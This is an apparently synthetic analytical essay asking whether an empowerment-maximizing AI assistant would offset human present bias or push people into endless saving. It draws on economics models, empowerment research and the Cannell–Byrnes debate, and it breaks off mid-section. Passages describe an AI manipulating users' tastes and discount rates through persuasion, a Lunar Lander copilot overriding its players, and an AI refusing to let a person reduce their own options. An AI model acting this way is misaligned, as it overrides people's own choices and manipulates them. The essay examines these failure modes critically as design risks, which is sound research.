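# Would an AI assistant that maximizes people's options correct present bias and undersaving?

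## Present bias, and what an assistant that maximizes human options would want

Ruth has 2,000 dollars to spare, which she can spend on a holiday this week or put into savings. For most of the past year she meant to save it, but now she would rather go away. Economists call this pattern present bias. People give extra weight to what happens now over everything later, so they reverse their earlier plans when the moment arrives. Present bias is a standard explanation of undersaving, which means saving less than some benchmark, though economists disagree about which benchmark to use. It also helps explain procrastination and why people put off learning skills that would raise their earnings.

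AI researchers have separately studied how a machine could help a person without knowing what she wants. One proposal is to have it increase her empowerment, a measure, usually in bits, of how much her actions can determine the future state of the world. In Ruth's case, an assistant with that objective would lean towards saving, because money in an account can still pay for a holiday, a laptop or part of a deposit on a flat, while money already spent on a holiday cannot pay for anything else. The same reasoning favours health and skills over leisure. This pull could offset the human tendency to save too little and put off effort, or it could overshoot and lead people into over-deferral, which means putting off enjoyment more than their own lifetime interest warrants.

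### The β–δ model

Economists usually write present bias down with two numbers, beta (β) and delta (δ). A person choosing today adds up satisfaction, u, like this:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is satisfaction now, u₁ is satisfaction one period from now, and so on. Delta is the steady discount factor for each further period of delay, say 0.95 a year. Beta is the factor by which the person marks down all future satisfaction relative to the present, whether it arrives next year or in thirty years. A beta of 1 means no present bias. Estimates of beta vary with the method and with what researchers measure, and 0.7 is used here as an illustration.

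Suppose the holiday would give Ruth 100 units of satisfaction in the year she takes it. If she saved the money instead, it would give her 130 units a year later, because it would have grown and would meet a more pressing need. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, she values the two options as follows.

| | Seen from a year ahead | Seen when the moment comes |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 0.7 × 0.95 × 100 = 66.5 | 100 |
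| Savings | 0.7 × 0.95² × 130 = 82.1 | 0.7 × 0.95 × 130 = 86.5 |

A year ahead, Ruth prefers to save, but when the time comes she prefers the holiday, although neither option has changed. At that distance, β multiplies the value of both options and cancels out. Once the holiday is immediate, β reduces only the value of the savings. Steady discounting alone cannot produce this reversal, because with β at 1 the savings are worth 1.235 times the holiday at both times. In this example, Ruth would keep to her plan if her β were above about 0.81.

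Economists who call the reversal a mistake judge it by the preference Ruth had in advance, because she held it for a year and dropped it only when the pleasure was immediately available. That standard is a choice, and the model does not prove it right.

Whether people foresee their own bias matters a great deal. A naive person expects to be free of it from tomorrow on, while a sophisticated person knows she will discount the future just as much tomorrow as she does today. Suppose a pension form takes Ruth 50 units of effort to fill in, and each day of delay takes 10 units from her retirement. (Over a few days δ is close enough to 1 to ignore.) Today, she counts the burden of filling it in now as 50 and the burden of filling it in tomorrow as 0.7 × (50 + 10) = 42. If she is naive, she puts it off, sincerely intending to do it tomorrow. She makes the same comparison every day, so she never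 fills in the form, even though she never decides against a pension.

Sophisticated Ruth has the same β but does not assume she will fill in the form tomorrow. Waiting two days costs 0.7 × 70 = 49, slightly less than the 50 it costs to act at once, but waiting three days costs 0.7 × 80 = 56. Since she would rather act at once than wait three days, she fills in the form within two.

Foreseeing one's own present bias does not always help with saving. Someone who expects to spend her savings at Christmas has less reason to add to them in October. But sophisticated people can use commitment devices to restrict their own later choices, such as an account that stays locked until a certain date. Naive people do not look for these devices because they see no need for them. An assistant designed to lean toward saving is interesting partly because it might reach them anyway.

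### Empowerment, in bits

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. They remark that people can answer yes with no bottle in sight and without imagining their lives with and without one. People also agree, more or less, that it is better to be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison. Salge, Glackin and Polani take the common element to be preparedness, or keeping options open. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had quantified this in 2005. Their examples were sugar for a bacterium and social status for a chimpanzee, and they added that "to a person more money means more opportunities and more options".

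Their idea was to treat the world as a communication channel. The person's action goes in at one end and a later state of the world comes out at the other. Information theory has a quantity for how much such a channel can carry, the channel capacity, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

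The letter s stands for the present situation, A for the action and S′ for the later state. H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits: a fair coin has 1 bit, and a draw among eight equally likely things has 3. The expression I is then the part of the uncertainty about the later state that disappears once an observer learns what the person did. The maximum runs over every way in which the person could choose her actions. (In the 2005 version S′ was what the agent itself could later sense. Many later researchers use the state of the world instead, partly because on the older definition an agent could score well by standing in front of a mirror.)

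When chance plays no role, empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach. Suppose a shop stocks eight different items, and Ruth has one token that buys any one of them. She can reach eight outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂(8) = 3 bits. If keeping the token also counts as an outcome, she can reach nine, and her empowerment is log₂(9) ≈ 3.17 bits.

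Once she buys something, whatever she does next in the shop leads to the same outcome, so the capacity is log₂(1) = 0. *Efficient Empowerment*, a 2015 paper on computing the measure quickly enough for robots, gives the general rule that capacity is zero where every action leads to the same next state. She loses 3 bits whether she bought the thing she had wanted for years or whatever lay nearest the till.

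Randomness does not add to the score. If a machine dispenses one of eight prizes at random, whichever button Ruth presses, her score is 0 bits, because knowing which button she pressed does not help predict the prize.

The token example comes out as it does because empowerment, as Salge and colleagues stress, measures only how the agent could affect the world. The agent need not use that influence, and it gets no credit for using it. Salge and colleagues also note that an algorithm that maximizes empowerment will not seek out a desired goal state that has low empowerment. A purchase that Ruth enjoys and cannot resell puts her in such a state.

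The empowerment formula also leaves out the person's goals, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly this can go. It uses a version of empowerment that scores whole sequences of states and lets the person react along the way. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot chooses between two settings. Under the first, she can attain any of the four goals, but a board of seven switches beside her is dead. Under the second, the switches work, but she can't attain any of the goals. The first setting scores 3.70 bits. The second scores 9, because at each of the three moves she can flip any one of the seven switches or leave them alone, and 3 × log₂(8) = 9. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the second setting.

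That is a contrived case, but the shop has its own version. A voucher for one of thirty nearly identical yoghurts is worth log₂(30), about 4.9 bits, as long as somebody can tell the yoghurts apart. It beats a choice among eight things Ruth would love. (Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count attainable goals in place of states, though a person who can attain any of eight goals for certain scores 3 bits with them too.)

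### Why the measure favours accumulation

Money is the simplest case. If Ruth has a second token and the shop will sell her the same item twice, she can leave with any of 36 combinations, worth 5.17 bits. With a third token there are 120 combinations, worth 6.91 bits. Each token adds fewer bits than the one before it (3, then 2.17, then 1.74), but always some. So the incentive to hold more money weakens as she gets richer but never reverses.

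Health and skills increase the options that money gives people. If a bad shoulder keeps Ruth from reaching the top shelf, which holds four of the eight items, her token is worth 2 bits. A healthy shoulder would add 1 bit on each visit. A driving licence would also add options by letting her reach the shops in the next town.

So the measure does not count against all spending. Say Ruth gets one token a week, which lapses if she does not use it, and treatment for her shoulder costs a token. An assistant that adds up her bits over a year sees a loss of 2 bits this week and a gain of 1 bit in each of the next 51 weeks, so it recommends the treatment. Spending on medicine, training and repairs to the car she drives to work also maintains her means, as does spending on food, up to a point. But a splendid dinner adds no more bits than a plain one, and if she spends the token on it, she can't use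 it to treat her shoulder.

Proponents accept this. Jacob Cannell argues in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that human empowerment could be nearly the whole aim of an advanced AI. In a comment under the essay, he wrote that an agent optimizing purely for a person's empowerment would always choose long-term empowerment over a short-term gain such as a nice meal for 100 dollars. He later narrowed the example to an expensive meal eaten at home alone, because he thinks most of what looks like spending empowerment converts one kind into another. Money spent on an evening with friends becomes social influence, and a costly submarine trip buys knowledge and a story to tell.

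There is something to that, and it makes Ruth's holiday hard to score. If she comes back rested and works better, revives an old friendship, or picks up some Portuguese, she has more options later, and the measure should count that. It gives no weight to her enjoyment of the warm evenings on the terrace. An assistant would need to estimate how much a week with an old friend adds to her later influence, and if its estimate were low, the assistant would favor saving the money.

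This tendency to favour building up money, skills and other means over using them is the assistant's accumulation bias. It runs opposite to present bias, so people might hope that one would correct the other, but the sizes of the two biases are unrelated. The formula for empowerment includes neither β, which measures present bias, nor u, the utility of spending. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would therefore push Ruth toward the savings account just as hard if she had no present bias (β = 1) and had already planned her spending well, or if she were a miser.

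### What researchers have tried

Designers like the objective because the assistant doesn't need to know the person's goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to guess her goal may guess B and open the wrong door. A robot that raises her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because A is too small for her, and it leaves D shut because D leads to the same place as C.

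In a grid-world test, a simulated person had to reach a goal, and an assistant could move heavy blocks out of the way. When the person was boxed in at the centre, the empowerment assistant got her to the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that treated every square as a possible goal and tried to infer the right one succeeded in half of the trials. When that assistant had only two candidate goals, one of them the true goal, it also succeeded every time and took fewer steps, about 2.6 on average against 4.8 for the empowerment assistant. Empowerment was the better objective only when the assistant had a poor idea of what the person wanted.

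Du and her co-authors then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must set a spacecraft down between two flags, with an AI copilot sharing the controls. They gave one copilot a small bonus for the player's empowerment, which they estimated roughly by how widely the lander's position could vary after random moves. People landed successfully 33% of the time with that copilot and 17% of the time with an otherwise identical one. But when the researchers set the bonus too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

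Hovering keeps every landing site available, but it looks uncomfortably like never drawing on a savings account. When a commenter raised the result, Cannell answered that the game is too short to show what the objective does over a long horizon, and that a lander with limited fuel and years of mission ahead would land safely because a crash ends all options. That answer works for landing, which in his story preserves the pilot's means, but it does not carry over to the solitary dinner.

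In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) built a version meant for longer horizons. Their "effective empowerment" measures the influence of the person's actual actions rather than of the best actions she could take. It adds up that influence over time with a discount, so the assistant has reason to act now to increase her influence later. They tested the assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, pairing it with a program that imitates human players rather than with real people. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random and 39 when it tried to infer the player's reward.

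They also come closest to offering a guarantee, proving that over a long enough horizon, greater effective empowerment raises a lower bound on people's average reward. The proof assumes that people's aims are spread evenly over all possible outcomes and that every state can eventually be reached from any other. Neither assumption fits human life very well. At seventy, Ruth cannot take the trip she skipped at thirty in the body she had then. Myers and his co-authors acknowledge the related risk that an assistant could have the unwanted effect of discouraging couples from having children, because a child removes many of their options for holiday travel.

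Researchers have since trained a coding assistant on the same idea. Nobody appears to have built a similar one for household money, so what it would tell Ruth can only be inferred from the formula and from games that last a few minutes.

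## The case that a pull toward accumulation would help

At thirty, Ruth does not know what she will want at sixty. She may want to open a bakery, move nearer a grandchild or pay for a new hip, and money, health and skill would help with any of these. Jacob Cannell builds his case in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* on this point, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. More resources and influence usually help an agent whatever its final goals are, so agents with very different goals end up pursuing the same means. AI safety researchers mainly treat this as a warning, because it suggests that an AI with almost any goal would seek power for itself. Cannell argues that an assistant can therefore serve Ruth without a detailed account of what she values, by building up the means that nearly all long-run goals depend on.

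He also doubts that such an account would be much use for the distant future. People's values drift, so errors in a model of what Ruth wants today compound with each year of extrapolation. An assistant that handles this uncertainty properly must allow for a very wide range of things she might come to want, and Cannell argues that for a wide class of goals this is equivalent to maximizing her options. Pensions pay out in money rather than goods for much the same reason. He claims that as the discount factor for each period approaches 1, the plans that gain a person the most power become the same as the plans that best satisfy her, whatever her goals are. He accepts that this holds only for some kinds of goals, and only when enough time passes between gaining the options and using them.

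The pull toward accumulation would reduce short-term satisfaction, as Cannell conceded in his remark about the 100-dollar meal. He also told a critic that "yes long-termism favors saving/investing over spending". He would have the AI learn people's short-term wants separately, but he thinks any departure from empowerment sacrifices long-run satisfaction for something sooner.

### Whether a better-informed person would save more

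Cannell thinks people would accept that tradeoff if they knew more. He writes that with far more knowledge and time to think, the better versions of ourselves would probably be much more long-termist. He argues that people discount the future because they cannot plan for it reliably, so anyone who gets better at foreseeing and steering it has less reason to discount it. Steven Byrnes's critique, *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), includes replies from Cannell, who adds in one of them that lower discount rates bring more success in the long run. He also points out that spending and saving already conflict inside human brains, so on this view the assistant would be taking one side of a conflict Ruth already has.

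Part of this is plausible. If Ruth saves little because she doubts that her pension fund will still exist in 2060, good information about the fund should make her save more. But present bias is different from doubt about the future. Suppose perfect foresight removed all of Ruth's ordinary discounting, so that δ rose from 0.95 to 1, while her β stayed at 0.7. On the day, she would value the savings at 0.7 × 130 = 91 and the holiday at 100, so she would still choose the holiday.

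The assistant's lack of present bias (β) helps the case more. If it discounts steadily, it ranks the holiday and the savings the same way a year ahead and on the day itself, so it will still support Ruth's plan to save when she is tempted to drop it. But it supports the plan because it is a plan to save, and it would have opposed a holiday she had looked forward to all year just as firmly.

Proponents also have some evidence that looking further ahead makes an assistant more helpful. Cannell describes a grid-world experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase the choices open to another agent, the leader. A large reward lay at the end of a narrow tunnel. An assistant with a long enough planning horizon moved aside to let the leader through, but one with a shorter horizon blocked the entrance, because an agent in a tunnel has few moves. A degree course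 similarly narrows Ruth's options for three years and widens them afterwards, so an assistant with a short planning horizon would talk her out of it.

### A theorem linking options to reward

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues give the case its main formal support. With a discount factor γ close enough to 1, their Theorem 3.1 states that

√E ≤ (k / e) × J, or equivalently J ≥ (e / k) × √E

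E is the person's effective empowerment, summed over time with discount γ. J is the average reward she obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is the constant 2.718. k measures how reliably she picks the better option. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the β used for present bias.) At k = 0 she acts at random, and when k is large she almost always chooses what is best for her.

With k = 5, an assistant that raises E from 0.25 to 1 raises the guaranteed minimum for J from about 0.27 to about 0.54. The person's actual reward could still fall from 0.9 to 0.6, since both values are above the minimum. The theorem therefore rules out very bad results for a highly empowered person, but it does not guarantee that each gain in empowerment makes her better off.

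The proof has two steps. Over a long enough horizon, a person's actions can reveal no more about later states of the world than about her goals. And her actions reveal her goals only to the extent that she does better by pursuing them than by acting at random. So if her actions strongly shape the future, she must be getting a good deal of what she wants.

J averages over everything the person might want. The proof assumes that she is equally likely to want any outcome, so a large bank balance on the day of her death is as likely to be her goal as a week with an old friend. Myers and colleagues note that the argument also works for other distributions, but only with a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want. To supply that term, an assistant would have to learn something about what people want, and the objective was attractive because it didn't require this.

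The theorem also assumes a long horizon, with a discount factor γ close enough to 1, but it gives no threshold. A discount factor of γ means looking about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead on average, so the value of 0.9 in the experiments corresponds to about ten steps. If each step were a month, an assistant looking thirty years ahead would need a γ of about 0.997.

The model of the person is the part that fits a present-biased saver worst. Myers and his co-authors assume that the person in the model can make random mistakes but discounts the future steadily, with the same γ as the assistant. She is therefore already as patient as the assistant that is supposed to make her more patient. The table applies their rule for choosing to Ruth's holiday, with δ = 0.95 and k = 0.05 per unit of satisfaction.

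| Ruth's chance of choosing to save | Deciding a year ahead | Deciding on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Steady discounting (β = 1) | 75% | 76% |
| Present bias (β = 0.7) | 69% | 34% |

The first row describes a person the theorem covers, who chooses wrongly about a quarter of the time no matter when she decides. No value of k can produce the second row, because under steady discounting the option she is more likely to choose in advance is also the one she is more likely to choose on the day. Someone could try to extend the proof by putting β into Ruth's valuations, but then her actions would reveal what she values at the moment of temptation. Any guarantee would probably cover her satisfaction by that valuation, which is the one the assistant is meant to correct. The theorem supports Cannell's claim that options serve most goals, on average and for patient people, but the claim that impatient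 people need the push requires other evidence.

### What people say they want

Behavioural economists have found that many people say they ought to save more than they do. When an employer enrols staff in a pension by default, most stay in, though they are free to leave. Some people also accept commitment devices, such as accounts that restrict access to their savings, even when these bring no other benefit, and a few pay for them. It is hard to explain why people would pay to lose access to their own money unless they expect to misuse it.

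These economists use such facts to argue for nudges, and they have not endorsed an AI that maximizes empowerment. A pension default applies to one decision, at a contribution rate somebody chose, and an employee can undo it with a form. Its defenders justify it by what employees say they want. An AI that maximizes empowerment would influence all of Ruth's decisions without regard to her plans, and how strongly it pushed would depend on how many options the money would buy. The economists' findings still help the case, because if people mostly err toward spending now, an assistant that leans toward saving will often lean toward what they had planned.

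This help may be easiest to accept when the problem is procrastination. Naive Ruth never filled in her pension form, because leaving it until tomorrow always seemed easier. Suppose an assistant fills in everything except the signature, which cuts the effort from 50 units to 5, while a day's delay still loses her 10. The burden of signing today is now 5, and the burden of signing tomorrow seems to her to be 0.7 × (5 + 10) = 10.5, so she signs today. The assistant didn't have to change her mind or tell her she was biased. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would have a reason to do this, since the pension widens her later options, though an assistant that did what she asked could do it too. Cannell expects an empowerment-maximizing system to use persuasion as well, and describes using "some clever words" to steer people toward greater future empowerment as low-hanging fruit.

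### Giving up one option to keep the others

Defenders of an assistant that maximizes options can argue that it could still support commitment devices. A locked savings account takes options away, but giving up an option sometimes leaves a person with more of them later. Someone who makes sure she can't get hold of an addictive drug loses one choice today but avoids an addiction that would take away far more. Similarly, a fence at the top of the stairs stops a toddler from going down them, but it also prevents a fall that could leave him unable to walk.

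Whether the formula gives the same answer depends on what the assistant assumes about the person. Suppose Ruth has eight outcomes open to her each week, or 3 bits, and a drug within reach would add a ninth, making 3.17 bits. If she ever takes it, she becomes dependent and has 1 bit a week from then on. An assistant that assumes she will always choose well calculates 52 × 3.17, or about 165 bits over a year with the drug in reach, against 156 without it, so it leaves the drug where it is. If the assistant instead predicts a 5% chance each week that she takes the drug, it expects about 19 weeks at 3.17 bits and 33 weeks at 1 bit, or about 92 bits in total. It would then help her put the drug out of reach.

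Standard empowerment assumes that Ruth will always choose well, because it is a maximum, and adding an option she can decline never lowers a maximum. A locked savings account has no value by this measure, because if Ruth could be trusted with the money, she wouldn't need the lock. Cannell's essay raises a closely related problem. Some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation treats the money as already theirs, although nobody could find the sequence. He proposes counting only what an agent could realistically do, which requires a realistic model of the agent.

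This requires a model of human irrationality, though some defenders deny it. They say a parent who puts up the fence relies on knowing more about stairs than her toddler does, and needs no theory of how toddlers go wrong. But she puts it up because she expects him to fall, and that expectation is a small model of his mistakes. With adults and money the model has to be much better, because it has to estimate how often Ruth will withdraw from the account and whether a withdrawal is a lapse or a sensible response to a broken boiler.

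Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have gone furthest toward building such a model into the objective. Their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, defines power as the ability to pursue many different goals, and its measure allows for people's bounded rationality, meaning the limits on how well they choose. In a later paper, they fault the older empowerment literature for leaving those limits out. Their AI doesn't need to know Ruth's goal, but it needs a model of how she would behave given each goal she might have. If she wanted a comfortable retirement and kept spending the money, the model could show that she was failing to reach it, and a locked account could then count as a gain in power. They assume the AI has this model from the start, so the hard work of telling lapses from choices has to be done before the objective is useful.

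### What the case depends on

The pull would do more good than harm only if present bias is common among the assistant's users. If only one user in five saves less than she had planned, the other four get a push they don't need.

To help, the pull toward accumulation also has to counter present bias, and it doesn't always. Present bias favours whatever is pleasant now, so it can delay a holiday that begins with a dull evening of comparing flights. If Ruth has spent a year meaning to visit Portugal and keeps putting off the booking, present bias is keeping her at home, and an assistant that encourages her to save the money makes the problem worse.

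Finally, the push has to be about the right size. On the day, Ruth's β lowers the value she puts on the savings from 123.5 to 86.5. A push worth 37 units would restore the ranking she had a year ahead. A push worth 60 would raise the value to 146.5, and she would then turn down a holiday worth 140 that she would have taken without the bias.

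## The case that it would put off enjoyment indefinitely

Nothing in an empowerment objective would stop the AI from pushing Ruth past the 37 units she needs. Several readers made this complaint in the comments under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, and Jacob Cannell answered most of them there. Charlie Steiner wrote that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would not care what he wanted the power for, and would oppose his using it, because using power spends it. Steven Byrnes agreed and added that the AI would want him to save up resources without ever spending them, and would want him to want that.

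Stephen Zhao worried that the assistant would be short-sighted if it planned only a little way ahead, and that if it planned far ahead, it "always gets you to hoard more money". He also pointed out that people sometimes want to commit themselves and accept the consequences, as when they go down in a deep-sea submarine, let others tie them to a tree in a protest, or have a child.

Cannell agreed that the AI would lean toward putting off enjoyment but doubted that this would govern people's lives. He told Steiner that an AI would have good reason to step in if someone were likely to lose much of their wealth through gambling or bad investments. Otherwise, he expected it to gain more by improving its own abilities than by supervising anyone's budget. He may be right about where a very capable AI would put most of its effort, but advising Ruth against a holiday takes almost no effort, and the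 AI would still score her higher if she stayed at home.

### An objective with no place to stop

Present bias reduces saving by a limited amount, so a correction has to stop once it has made up that amount. In the standard economic account, Ruth should save until one more dollar would bring her as much satisfaction spent today as saved, after allowing for interest and her long-run discount factor, δ. Beyond that point, she gives up more enjoyment by saving than she gains. An assistant can find the point only if it knows what she enjoys and how much, and empowerment measures neither.

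The shop with eight items shows what happens instead. Suppose Ruth gets one token a year, tokens never expire, and she uses up whatever she buys within the year. Each year the assistant calculates how many bits she will have next year, after she gets her new token, both if she buys one item now and if she buys nothing.

| Year | Tokens she has saved | Bits next year if she buys one item | Bits next year if she buys nothing | Gain from buying nothing |
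|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 5.17 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.17 | 6.91 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.25 | 14.96 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 30 | 23.30 | 23.59 | 0.29 |

The gain from waiting shrinks every year but never reaches zero, and the assistant has nothing to weigh against it, so after thirty years Ruth has thirty tokens and has bought nothing. If enjoying an item counted for even half a bit, the same comparison would favour her first purchase in year 16, but the objective gives enjoyment no value.

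Byrnes describes the same problem in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. He explains that an AI that aims for people to have power later would keep them from using it now, because they could use it in ways that leave them less later. There is always a later time to save for, so the time to spend never arrives. The assistant would keep putting off Ruth's holidays, as she kept putting off her pension form when she was naive.

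Cannell replied that an AI maximizing future empowerment matches only the long-term part of what people want, and that "Long term utility never wants us to ‘cash’ in empowerment". That comes close to granting the objection. His remedy, the separate model of short-term wants, would give the AI a reason to let people spend their empowerment, which maximizing empowerment alone does not. He also suggested an AI that maximizes people's empowerment only in one stated year, such as 2048. Someone would still have to choose the year, but Byrnes agreed that such an AI's goal would not depend on how people used their power in 2049.

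Ruth's death does not give the assistant a point at which to recommend enjoyment either. If it knew a year was her last, saved tokens would add nothing to the next year's options, so the gain from buying nothing would fall to zero. The assistant would stop objecting to the holiday but would still have no reason to recommend it. Since nobody knows which year will be the last, the gain only shrinks in line with her chance of surviving another year. Cannell notes that death limits how far ahead it makes sense to plan, but he expects a well-designed AI to work on abolishing death, which would remove the limit.

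### Why the pull reaches what people want

At any single moment, Ruth's empowerment doesn't depend on her tastes. With one token and eight items on the shelf, she has 3 bits whether she longs for one of them or is bored by all of them. But her tastes do affect the total for an assistant that adds up her bits over several years, because it has to predict how many tokens she will have, and that depends on how often she gives in and buys something.

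Suppose she gets a token a year for ten years and always spends it. She has 3 bits each year, or 30 in all. If the assistant talks her out of only the first purchase, she carries one spare token from then on and has 5.17 bits in each of the other nine years, which raises the total to about 50. If it persuades her that she doesn't care for shopping, she saves every token and the total is about 96. Changing her taste gains 66 bits, more than three times as much as preventing one purchase.

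Persuasion also scores higher than force on this measure. If the assistant froze her account for the first year, she could no longer choose among the eight items and would lose that year's 3 bits. If it persuaded her to buy nothing, all eight items would remain available and she would keep the 3 bits. An assistant could therefore leave every option open and still persuade her never to take one.

Byrnes compared two ways an AI could spend Monday. It could gather resources and hand them to a person on Tuesday to use for the rest of their life, which would be good. Or it could make the person hungrier for power, so that they gather resources better from Tuesday on, which would be bad. He could not see how the formula would treat the two cases differently. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than any human would make more wealth by working directly than by brainwashing people into working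 for it. That answer deals with earning but not spending, because however much the AI earned for Ruth, she would have more left if she didn't want to spend it.

He also insisted that such an AI would have no incentive to change anyone's long-term goals, though he allowed in a footnote that it might have an incentive to change their discount rate to match its own. That exception matters a great deal for saving. Suppose Ruth has no present bias and must choose between a holiday worth 125 now and savings worth 130 in a year. With δ at 0.95, she values the savings at 123.5 and takes the holiday, which economists would not generally call a mistake. If the assistant persuaded her to raise δ to 1, she would stay at home. If waiting another year always made the holiday a little better, she would put it off every year, even though her long-term goals had not changed.

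Cannell's other safeguard is identity. To compute Ruth's empowerment in 2060, the AI has to identify someone in 2060 who is still Ruth, so it cannot change her beyond recognition. Steiner replied that the AI would still go on changing her within that limit. The limit does little to protect her holidays, since people often become thriftier without turning into someone else. Cannell partly accepted his own rewording of the complaint, which was that the AI would erase the practical differences between a person and the most long-termist version of that person. Without some mechanism to preserve identity, he wrote, it would favor constant sacrifice for the long term.

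### The copilot that hovered

Ruth might overrule her assistant. Cannell argues that an AI seeking her empowerment would also seek to give her power over itself, so it could not cancel out her goals. A commenter, JenniferRM, asked what the AI would do if she decided to end her life after 500 full years. Cannell said that an AI optimizing only for her empowerment would not want her ever to give up, and he considers that the right result. Zhao objected that several countries allow euthanasia. JenniferRM's example also applies to smaller decisions. If she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to reduce her empowerment to zero, she would probably have to do the same to reduce it slightly, as Ruth does whenever she pays for a holiday.

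The copilot in the Lunar Lander game did override people, hovering when its empowerment bonus was too large. Du and colleagues rewarded it when it and the pilot landed between the flags, and added the empowerment bonus multiplied by a weight. The copilot could not see the flags and had only the lander's motion and the pilot's last 20 actions as information.

They chose the weight by testing values from 0.00001 to 10 with flawed computer pilots as stand-ins for people. A weight of 0.001 gave the best results, and the table shows the percentage of successful landings at that setting.

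| Computer pilot | Alone | With a copilot that had no empowerment bonus | With a copilot that had the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The 20 human players then practised for 25 rounds and played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Half the players started with each copilot, so that their growing skill wouldn't favour either one. They landed about twice as often with the bonus as without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also rated the copilot with the bonus higher for making parts of the task easier, at 6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale. Some commented that it steadied the lander but left them less control of the sideways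 thrusters.

Du and colleagues report the hovering briefly and give no numbers for it. The copilot concentrated more on keeping the lander stable as they raised the weight on empowerment, but they do not say at what weight it began to hover. An invented example shows how the hovering could happen. Suppose a landing earns 100 points, running out of time loses 100, and a hovering lander scores 10 for empowerment, before weighting, at each of the 1,000 steps in a full round. At a weight of 0.001, hovering for the full round earns 10 points and loses 100, so the copilot lands. At a weight of 0.1, it earns 1,000 and loses 100, so the copilot hovers.

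Cannell called this a tuning problem, because the copilot worked as intended when the weight was right. Zhao thought it showed that human empowerment is not a safe thing to maximize. A good weight existed, as Cannell says, but only because the rest of the reward was for landing, and the researchers found that weight by counting landings. An assistant that maximizes empowerment alone has no other reward to balance against it. To tune an assistant for Ruth's finances, a designer would have to count something like good holidays, which requires knowing what she enjoys.

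Cannell also answered that a longer mission would give a lander reason to come down safely, which is plausible. For savers, though, a longer horizon gives the assistant more reason to put off spending, as Zhao had warned, because each unspent dollar then adds options over more years. Extending the horizon could therefore stop landers from hovering but make hoarding worse. The experiment was also small, with a crude stand-in for empowerment, and it cannot show how an assistant would handle a household budget.

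### Spending that buys something else

Cannell's best reply is that much spending, such as an evening out with friends, only converts one kind of power into another. This refutes the idea that an empowerment-maximizing assistant would turn Ruth into a recluse, because if it understood how much friends matter to a person's prospects, it would sometimes tell her to go out more.

But some ways of spending money bring more influence than others, and the assistant would look for the best one. Suppose 200 dollars will pay for dinner with an old school friend or for a place at a trade dinner where Ruth would meet three possible employers. The assistant would probably choose the trade dinner. Steiner made this point more generally by comparing Cannell with Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who had tried to derive human values from a different simple quantity, surprising compressibility. Music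 is compressible, but an AI that maximized compressibility would not produce music, because other things would score higher. Steiner thinks that an AI that maximized empowerment would likewise not produce friendship, which people like for other reasons and then notice is also useful.

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes imagines a future system of automatic contracts that coordinates people better than trust and friendship do. An AI maximizing human power would then have reason to set up the contracts and let those feelings disappear. Cannell expects the AI to preserve the feelings, because it would also have a learned model of short-term wants, a cautious definition of the humanity it serves, and some control over the discount schedule. Designers would have to add the learned model and the control over the discount schedule to the objective, and the model would need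 the knowledge of people's wants that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some spending also does nothing to expand a person's later options. Suppose Ruth's oldest friend is dying in Lisbon. A flight to see her would cost 400 dollars and leave Ruth with no more influence or skill than before. An assistant might count the reputation for loyalty she would gain, but then it would be valuing the visit for something she doesn't care about.

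Cannell accepts that the solitary expensive meal is a real conflict. He thinks such conflicts will matter much less to posthumans, who could have almost any pleasure at any time for free. Ruth has a salary and perhaps fifty years left, so if she puts off a pleasure too long, she will often never have it. An assistant with this objective would give the same advice to people who already put off such pleasures too long.

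## Whether people save and study too little, and by what standard

An assistant that always favors saving can help Ruth only if she saves too little, and economists need a standard to say what counts as too little. Most economists who study present bias use the long-run criterion, which judges a choice by the preferences a person held before the temptation arrived. In the β–δ model, this means setting β to 1 and leaving δ unchanged. By that measure, Ruth's savings are worth 123.5 units on the day and the holiday is worth 100, so she loses 23.5 units by taking the holiday.

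An assistant that adopted the criterion would favor Ruth's earlier plan, whatever it was. If she had planned the holiday and then lost her nerve while booking it, this assistant would encourage her to book, but an empowerment-maximizing assistant would not.

### Whether the earlier preference should win

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a more cautious rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under this rule, one option is better for a person than another only if she never picks the second when both are available, regardless of circumstances such as the time of day, the order of a menu or how soon the reward comes. Where her choices conflict, whoever decides on her behalf has to "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

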